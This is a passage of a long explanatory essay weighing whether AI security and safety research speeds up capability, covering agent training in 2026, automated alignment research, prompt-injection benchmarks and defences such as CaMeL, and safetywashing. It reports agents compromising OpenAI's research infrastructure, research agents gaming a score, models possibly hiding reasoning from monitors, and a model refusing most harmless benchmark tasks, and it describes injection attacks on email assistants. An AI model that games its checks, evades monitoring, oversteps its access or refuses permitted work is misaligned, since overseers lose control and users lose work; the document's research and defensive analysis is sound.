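| −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
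| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The acceleration breaks even when *v* = 1/*r*. If 0.9 days come back for each day lost now, a later day needs to be worth only slightly more than a day now, but if only 0.1 days come back, it needs to be worth ten. If nothing comes back, the acceleration is a loss however valuable later days are. Christiano thought *v* could well be higher than two, especially for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do.

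Christiano's central guesses give a net effect of exactly zero, so anything left out of the sum can decide whether the result is positive or negative. The main omission is his first reason, that agents made of readable steps are a safer kind of AI. If *s* is that benefit, for which he gave no number, the net effect is *s* + *r* × *v* − 1. When the other terms cancel, whether speeding up agents is good or bad depends on whether *s* is positive or negative.

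Readers raised other omissions. One pointed out that the sum ignores the possibility that the next big jump in capability could be catastrophic, in which case an extra day after it may be worth nothing. Another argued that people who work on agents now will learn how to build them and will then be quicker to use stronger models when those arrive, which would lower *r*.

The first row of the table lies outside Christiano's range, but he noted that *r* could be negative. If all AI research sped up by one day, everything would arrive one day sooner and none of that day would be regained later, so *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thought it was above zero for neglected work and below zero for work that already gets heavy investment. His estimate of 0.5 therefore depends on agents being neglected, as they were in 2023.

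### The reply about end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that Christiano had described only one kind of agent. He expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the training is end to end, the score depends on the finished job, so the steps in between don't have to make sense to a person.

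An email assistant trained to get invoices paid would learn whatever gets them paid, which might include splitting a payment to stay under the limit above which the user must approve it. Habryka thought this kind of training was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to align it. He also predicted that models would do more of their reasoning internally, so what they wrote down would be a less faithful account of it. In the sum, he thought *s* was negative. He still thought that publishing information about capability was good overall, which is consistent because the case for publishing doesn't depend on agents being safe.

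Christiano replied that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying people. He expected them to keep breaking tasks into understandable pieces and using tools designed for people, even after reinforcement learning. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance.

Christiano also thought that what developers reward matters more than whether they use reinforcement learning. They can reward an action for its consequences, or they can ask an overseer to judge it without seeing the consequences. An overseer who reads the assistant's plan to split the payment can mark it down, even though it would have worked. Christiano considered training on such judgments about as safe as training a model to imitate people.

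### How developers train agents in 2026

Habryka's prediction about training methods has held up better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard stage in building the company's latest models. OpenAI runs this training in containers, closed-off software environments where an agent can act. It had to temporarily shut down the container service in July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

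OpenAI has also trained a model specifically for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it. This is roughly the kind of agent that Habryka expected. Christiano's argument also depends on how much of the reward comes from outcomes rather than judgements of individual steps, and companies tend not to disclose that split.

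Agents' reasoning is still partly readable. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) told NIST in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that agents typically produce visible reasoning as they work, and that developers must preserve people's ability to monitor it. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, he thinks advanced models can manipulate their reasoning, or complete tasks without writing down anything useful.

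The premise that work on agent capabilities is neglected has clearly failed. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Easy improvements still turn up. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, by changing two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. But with this much money in the field, somebody is likely to find such gains soon, leaving few to accumulate.

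By Christiano's rule, *r* for agents is now probably zero or below. With *r* at −0.2 and *v* at 2, the net effect of a day's acceleration is −1.4 days. The value of *v* may also have fallen, since some of the increase he expected has already happened and made today's time more valuable. In 2023 the argument implied that speeding up agents had no net effect. It now suggests that doing so does net harm unless *s* is large, and the evidence on written reasoning makes a large *s* harder to believe. His case for publishing what agents can do holds up better, because it never depended on agents being neglected.

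### Whether better security means faster progress

If a good filter against prompt injection leads companies to use more agents, the agents' developers will have more money to spend on the next model. Security research would then speed up capability research without directly improving any model.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, argued for the first half of this chain in May 2026. Its paper *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, cites a statement by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that security concerns in government agencies "hinder adoption today". The paper proposes security standards for developers and for institutions that use agents, government funding for reliability research, and antitrust guidance that would let AI companies share information about threats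 without fear of prosecution.

Crovitz and his co-authors count faster adoption as a benefit. They expect agents to make companies more productive, government agencies more efficient and soldiers more lethal. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could accept this forecast and still consider faster adoption harmful.

The forecast may be too strong. Much of the evidence is organisations' own explanations for their delays, and they may cite security because it is a respectable reason. Crovitz and colleagues also blame a risk-averse culture in government, which a better filter wouldn't change.

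Hayum and colleagues, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, agree that security is increasingly a bigger barrier than capability. They think the barrier is lower when only trusted people can write what the agent reads, as with a coding agent used only by a company's own staff, and higher when strangers can reach the agent, as they can by email. A defence against prompt injection would therefore make the most difference to agents that deal with the public.

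Weak security doesn't always slow adoption. Hayum and colleagues expect that either organisations will become too cautious and adoption will stall, or adoption will continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Both seem to be happening, among different users. Government agencies are holding back. Meanwhile, OpenClaw, a platform that keeps an agent running and acting on a user's behalf, became popular in late January 2026 and was soon one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever, although Hayum and colleagues describe its agents as often insecure and unreliable.

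This is a problem for anyone who would hold back security research to slow AI down. Holding it back would slow careful users most, while careless users would carry on until something went wrong. A breach might then slow progress more than caution had. After its own security failure in July, OpenAI took safety measures that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. But relying on breaches means letting other people suffer the damage, with no assurance that the pause will last.

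### From adoption to computing power

The second half of the argument is that adoption brings in money, which helps companies make AI more capable. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for computing power. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The research group Epoch AI also finds that revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

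As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a new defence won over enough cautious customers to make revenue permanently 10% higher than it would have been. Revenue that grows eightfold in a year grows by 10% in about 17 days (365 × ln 1.1 ÷ ln 8), so the companies would reach every later level of revenue about 17 days early. At the growth rate of 2024, they would reach it about 30 days early. If research kept pace exactly with revenue, each level of capability would also arrive that much earlier.

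For a single project, 17 days looks like an upper estimate, because ten per cent is a lot to credit to one defence and research may not keep pace with revenue. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may capture a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how much computing power the world can produce, so extra revenue would buy less of it. Many security projects together could have a larger effect than one, but a funder considering a single project can compare the 17 days with the attacks that the defence would prevent for as long as people use it.

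Revenue also grew at these rates despite the security worries, which may be holding back particular customers but have hardly slowed the industry as a whole.

### Agents as research workers

One kind of research can also help the other more directly than through adoption, because agents now do research. A team that makes an agent better at writing and running experiments has, in principle, helped everyone who runs experiments, including safety researchers. OpenAI gives this as one reason it is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says the system could also be an automated safety researcher.

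In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September report with the same main title, measured how uneven this help is. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over that time, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

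Agents' results vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement about research. When asked about certain ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people with them, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce some of the key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

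In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to estimate how much help from AI speeds up a company as a whole. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the investigation. METR found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also concerns capability, so it doesn't show that safety research has sped up by the same factor.

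### What agents have done for safety research

The best evidence that agents can do safety research comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that people can't fully check. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

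gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 50% and the strong model could score 80% with perfect supervision, a strong model score of 57% means it has recovered 23% of the gap.

In the experiment, two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days. They shared findings on a forum and submitted ideas to a server that returned scores, and they recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

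The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It had chosen a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledged that alignment problems are often "fuzzier" than capability problems. The result therefore probably overstates how well agents can do safety research.

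In a later study, Anthropic had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it, then tried again. For each kind, it closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. On deception it closed 85% on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%.

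Claude's lead over the people is smaller than that comparison suggests. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the people had up to eight hours and no chance to test and revise their proposals. Claude's best method for deception also beat the best human proposal by only 20%, a much smaller margin than its lead over the human average. Perhaps more impressively, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now use to make models better agents.

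Both studies also show how safety research can help capability. A way to get full performance from a strong model with a poor teacher would help anyone who trains models, and the experiment measured this partly on mathematics and coding. Anthropic has published the software that runs its research agents so that others can align their own models, but the same loop of proposing, training and testing would presumably work for raising capability scores too.

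### Whether safety research can keep up

If agents doubled the speed of every kind of research, safety researchers would do the same amount of work for each new generation of models in half the time. In practice, agents will speed up some parts of the work but not others.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop its next agent, safety researchers need 12 months to prepare for it, and AI doubles the speed of any work people delegate to it. If the company can delegate 10 months of its work, it will finish in 7 months (2 + 10/2). If the safety researchers can delegate only 6 months of theirs, they will finish in 9 months (6 + 6/2), two months after the agent is ready. But if the company spends 8 of its 12 months waiting for computing power and delegates the other 4, it will need 10 months (8 + 4/2), and the safety researchers will finish first.

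Each case has some support. Anthropic thinks agents may produce ideas so easily that checking the results becomes the bottleneck in alignment research, which would favour capability. OpenAI expects computing power to become more of a constraint on progress as other bottlenecks shrink, which would favour safety. A shortage of people would also favour safety, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment with nine agents, that alignment research has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents could take on some of that backlog if companies give them the computing power.

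OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has gone further, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

A rule that covers only some models may slow research less than people expect. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, where use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new restrictions free up.

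## Controlled experiments: can an agent be made safer without being made more capable?

Spillovers through money and research speed take years to appear, and nobody can rerun history without a particular safety project to measure its effect. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether a team can make one agent safer without also making it better at its tasks. Researchers usually run an agent through a set of tasks and attacks, add a defence to the software around the model, and repeat the same tasks and attacks. Because the model stays the same, any fall in the attack success rate can't be due to a smarter model.

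### Why one score is not enough

An assistant that never opens an email will resist every attack sent by email, so these experiments measure usefulness as well as safety. OS-Harm, a benchmark from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and Carnegie Mellon University, adds a risk to each of a set of ordinary computer tasks, such as managing email. The user might ask the agent to commit fraud, an email might contain a prompt injection, or the agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, OS-Harm scores each attempt for both task completion and harmful behaviour so that very primitive agents don't get high marks.

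Many researchers study prompt injection using the test set from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank, with invented messages and transactions. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. *AgentDojo* reports utility without an attack, utility under attack, and the attack success rate. Ordinary code calculates these by checking what has changed in the simulated accounts, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge.

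Some results would be very misleading without the utility figure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With no added defence, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded, but the model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. They suspect the model associates AgentDojo's simulated accounts with attacks, so it might refuse much less in real use.

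An agent's capability can change even when the model is held fixed, because it also depends on the scaffold. When Debenedetti and colleagues added simple defences to an agent built on GPT-4o, many of them increased the number of harmless tasks it completed, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's original instructions. A developer with no interest in security might have made the same changes. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a possible injection reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, because it raised too many false alarms.

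One of the most effective of these early defences had the model choose its tools before it read anything an outsider might have written. An assistant asked only to summarise email, for example, would have no tool for sending it. The defence cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools the agent needed for its task were also enough to carry out the attack.

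### How CaMeL keeps instructions apart from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this idea much further. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", where "capabilities" means permissions attached to data rather than abilities. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, one of which never sees untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't modify the model, so a company can use it even with a model whose internals it can't inspect.

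Suppose a user tells the email assistant to send last year's accounts to the address in Maria's latest email. The first model, the planner, reads only this request and the tool descriptions, not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches Maria's email, finds the address in it, fetches the accounts, and sends them to that address.

The interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program. It fetches the email, passes the text to a second, quarantined model, and asks for an email address. An attacker may have written that text. If it contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't forward anything because it has no tools and can only return a value, although that value could still be the wrong address.

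The permissions guard against the wrong address. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it, and anything the program computes from it, as untrusted. The accounts' label might let only the user and Maria read them. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the action. A policy on sending files could deny any address that doesn't belong to a permitted reader. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a policy that lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

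If the interpreter works correctly, nothing in an email can add a step to the program. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

However, the guarantee covers only which steps the agent can take. An email containing false claims can still produce a false summary. If the program does one thing when an invoice is overdue and another when it isn't, an attacker who writes the invoice can choose which one happens. CaMeL also does little about an agent's own mistakes. If the planner misidentifies the messages the user wants to delete, it will write the wrong program, and the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids it.

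Label tracking also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one that works roughly like this. A program sets a note to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if a private bank balance is below a threshold. If the balance is low, the interpreter changes the note and marks it as secret, because it now depends on the balance. If the balance is high, the note is never changed and stays public, but anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high.

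### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AgentDojo with and without CaMeL, whose policies they switched off. In each task, one agent assigned jobs to other agents that specialized in email, calendars and so on. Each model faced 949 attacks in each condition.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
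|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, attacks almost stopped working, and every model completed fewer tasks. This is very clear evidence that a team can make an agent more secure without making it more capable. But the loss of capability can be very large. GPT-4.1 failed about half of the tasks it had been able to complete. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 13 percentage points with no measurable security gain, since none of the attacks had worked on it before. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, the five models' scores fell by an average of 21.6 points with CaMeL.

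Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in Maria's email, the planner can't work out which steps to include, because they depend on the email's contents. An ordinary agent would read the email before choosing its steps.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies switched on. Garby and colleagues found that the policies halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks, and at least 17 of the others failed because a policy blocked a harmless plan. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so some of the other failures may have had nothing to do with the defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97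 tasks but stopped all 629 attacks. That result comes from the developers of a rival system, which completed 59 tasks, and they had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Securing each agent separately doesn't secure a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The applications database also contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents correctly treated this text as untrusted data. But one of them put the summary into a message to the third agent, whose planner treated the message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data out.

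The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, makes an agent send instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the data. No attack succeeded against it on any of the five models. It reduced utility by a further 1 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model.

CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL into CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program against such rules before any of it runs. This matters for safety as well as security, because the checks can catch unsafe plans even when nobody is attacking the agent. In one such test, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans that the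 researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't express.

Garby and colleagues addressed the gaps in label tracking by designing a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels don't leak in this way. An agent they built in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policies. In both successful attacks, the agent's plan used an override that marks untrusted data as trusted.

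CaMeL is hardest to apply to agents that look at a screen and click, because the planner has to write a program for a screen it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. They report that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked, and 28% with one attempt. They also report that small open models improved by up to 19%, but a separate frontier model wrote the plans, so this isn't a fixed-model result. This figure also counts a task as a success if any of several attempts worked.

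A defence may also stop working in a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control based on CaMeL's main principle on agents that type operating system commands, and found no clear reduction in attacks. Of the defences added in that experiment, only the one that acted on the model itself made a measurable difference.

### Training the model to resist attacks

Developers can also train a model to follow the user's instructions and to treat everything else it reads as information. This usually reduces utility far less than CaMeL does. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports a loss of at most 2.7 percentage points on any of its utility benchmarks, although an earlier version of the method, SecAlign, had considerably reduced agents' performance. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another method that largely preserved the general ability of a small Llama model.

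*SecPO* (2026) reports one of the best recent results. The trained model performed about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. The most successful of three strong attacks that adapt to the defence worked 13.3% of the time. The corresponding figure for Meta-SecAlign was 94.0%. This is a big improvement, but a 13.3% success rate is still a serious threat when an assistant has access to someone's bank account. Unlike CaMeL, training doesn't guarantee that an email can't add a step.

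Training a defense into the model also makes it harder to rule out a spillover into capability. Switching CaMeL off restores the original agent exactly. Training changes the model's weights, which affect everything the model does, so researchers have to look for side effects one benchmark at a time. For example, a model that has learned whose instructions to follow might also be better at keeping to the user's request during a long job, which would make it a more capable agent. Level scores on nine benchmarks are good evidence against a large effect on the skills they test, but weaker evidence about other skills.

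The same difficulty applies to training a model to follow safety rules. If it learns to check with the user before deleting anything, it may complete more tasks because it makes fewer mistakes, or it may complete fewer because it keeps stopping to ask.

### Changing how a team of agents works

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of agents may behave less safely than one agent running on the same model, and what would fix it. Unlike prompt injection, this safety problem doesn't involve an attacker.

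In the main experiment, Claude models had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for at most 14 (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000), so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

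In some runs a single agent wrote the program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Each model typically had about 30 runs in each setup. With one model, Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's, although the gap varied a lot between models and tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable approach was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

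To find out why, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement these three behaviours explained.

| Compared with the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
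|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

Most of the difference between the single agent and the team depended on whether anyone checked the whole program and dealt with what they found. Coders in a team tended to finish their own part and leave the rest to others, and a safety lead fixed this. The specification seems instead to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

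The researchers tested whether these changes worked only because they reminded the agents to care about safety. They gave some single agents two extra sentences about being responsible for safety, and teams with both a lead and a specification did about as well as those agents.

The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the same combination was still the most reliable, but for one of the models it closed only part of the gap. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, and an independent ethics lead improved the ethical ratings of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1.

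The models were the same throughout, so better models can't explain these gains. But the experiment couldn't show that safety can improve without a worse score for cost, because the two goals conflicted by design. A program that treated every patient for sepsis would get a perfect safety score and the worst possible score for cost, much like the assistant that never opens an email. Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to match the single agent's balance between the goals, which is reasonable if one trusts that agent's judgement. They tested only Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

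### Weighing the security cost

A buyer has to weigh the attacks that a defence would stop against the utility, time or money that people lose by adding it.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed, out of 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Attacks that succeed, out of 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Extra running cost per task | $0 | $0.10 |

The 8-point drop in completed tasks can't be weighed directly against the 28-point drop in successful attacks, because a real assistant doesn't face one attack for every task. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 and a successful attack does $2,000 of damage. The defence then costs $50 per 100 tasks (8 × $5 in lost work, plus 100 × $0.10) and saves an average of $560 per attempted attack (0.28 × $2,000). It pays for itself if there is more than one attempted attack per 1,120 tasks (100 × 560 ÷ 50).

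An assistant that reads email from the public might easily face more attacks than that. A coding agent that reads only its own company's files may well face fewer, and its buyer would then be better off without the defence.

Whether the defence is worth buying depends on how much damage an attack can do. If the assistant can reach client files and a leak would cost $200,000, the defence is worth buying even at one attack per 112,000 tasks. It also depends on which tasks are lost. With a defence like CaMeL, the agent tends to fail at tasks where it needs to read something before it can decide what to do. A buyer whose staff mostly give it tasks like that would lose far more than 8 in 100.

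Finally, attackers may get better at beating the defence. If 15 attacks in 100 succeed instead of 2, the defence saves only $300 per attack, and the break-even point moves to one attack per 600 tasks.

### Old tests and new attackers

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, which get easier to resist as models improve and developers learn what is in them. With no defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo. The researchers warn that this does not show immunity, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model included. Newer tests are more demanding. AgentDyn, used in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores them all will do badly.

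A defence can also look strong because nobody has tried to get round it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack and is still weak. Meta-SecAlign, for example, did well on its own tests but failed 94.0% of the time against the strongest adaptive attack in the later comparison. A buyer should therefore give much more weight to tests in which the attackers knew about the defence and had time to adapt to it. CaMeL's guarantee should stay reliable for longer than a test score, but attackers can adapt to CaMeL too, by targeting what the guarantee doesn't cover.

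The tests are also fairly small. With 97 tasks, the margin of error on utility is often about 9 percentage points, so a defence that seems to leave utility unchanged might lower it by several points, or even make the agent slightly more capable. For attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

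## Comparisons across models: does safety rise with capability?

The experiments with CaMeL and other defences held the model fixed, but developers release new models every few months and most users switch to them. If newer models are safer simply because they are more capable, people who fund safety research could leave much of the work to capability researchers. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same safety tests and checking whether the more capable ones get better scores.

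### Turning capability into one number

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for about 20 safety tests. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, and the paper quantified their idea of comparing safety gains with capability gains.

To measure capability with a single number, the researchers first tested each model on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. This sum works as a score for general capability if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It accounted for 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among the study's 26 chat models.

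Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test. A test's capabilities correlation measures how closely its ranking agrees with the capability ranking. It is 100% when the two rankings are identical, 0% when they are unrelated, and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models take two capability benchmarks and two safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
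|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −2.12 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −0.35 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.35 | 55 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.12 | 75 | 60 |

The maths scores average 50 and the coding scores average 40, both with a standard deviation of 20. Model B's rescaled scores are therefore −0.5 for maths and 0 for coding. Because there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. For B, that is −0.5 ÷ 1.41 = −0.35.

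From weakest to strongest, the models rank A, B, D, C, E. Write *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models. Then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Ranked by truthfulness, the models are A, B, C, D, E. This matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Ranked by resistance to attacks, they are D, B, E, A, C. The sum of *d*² is 18 and the correlation with capability is only 10%.

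A developer who replaced model B with model E could advertise a 30-point gain in truthfulness after only making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which means passing off a capability improvement as a safety improvement. They think it often happens without intent to deceive. People tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, and researchers who apply for safety grants have a reason to call their work safety research.

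The correlation uses only ranks, so it doesn't show how much safety rises. If the five models had scored between 50.1 and 50.5 on truthfulness, in the same order, the correlation would still be 90%, but the differences between them would be too small to notice.

### Which tests followed capability in 2024

The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher score on each test means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

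| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −31.4% |
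| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. By that standard, the top four tests, like about half of all the safety tests in the study, measured much the same thing as the capability benchmarks. The table includes GPQA because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

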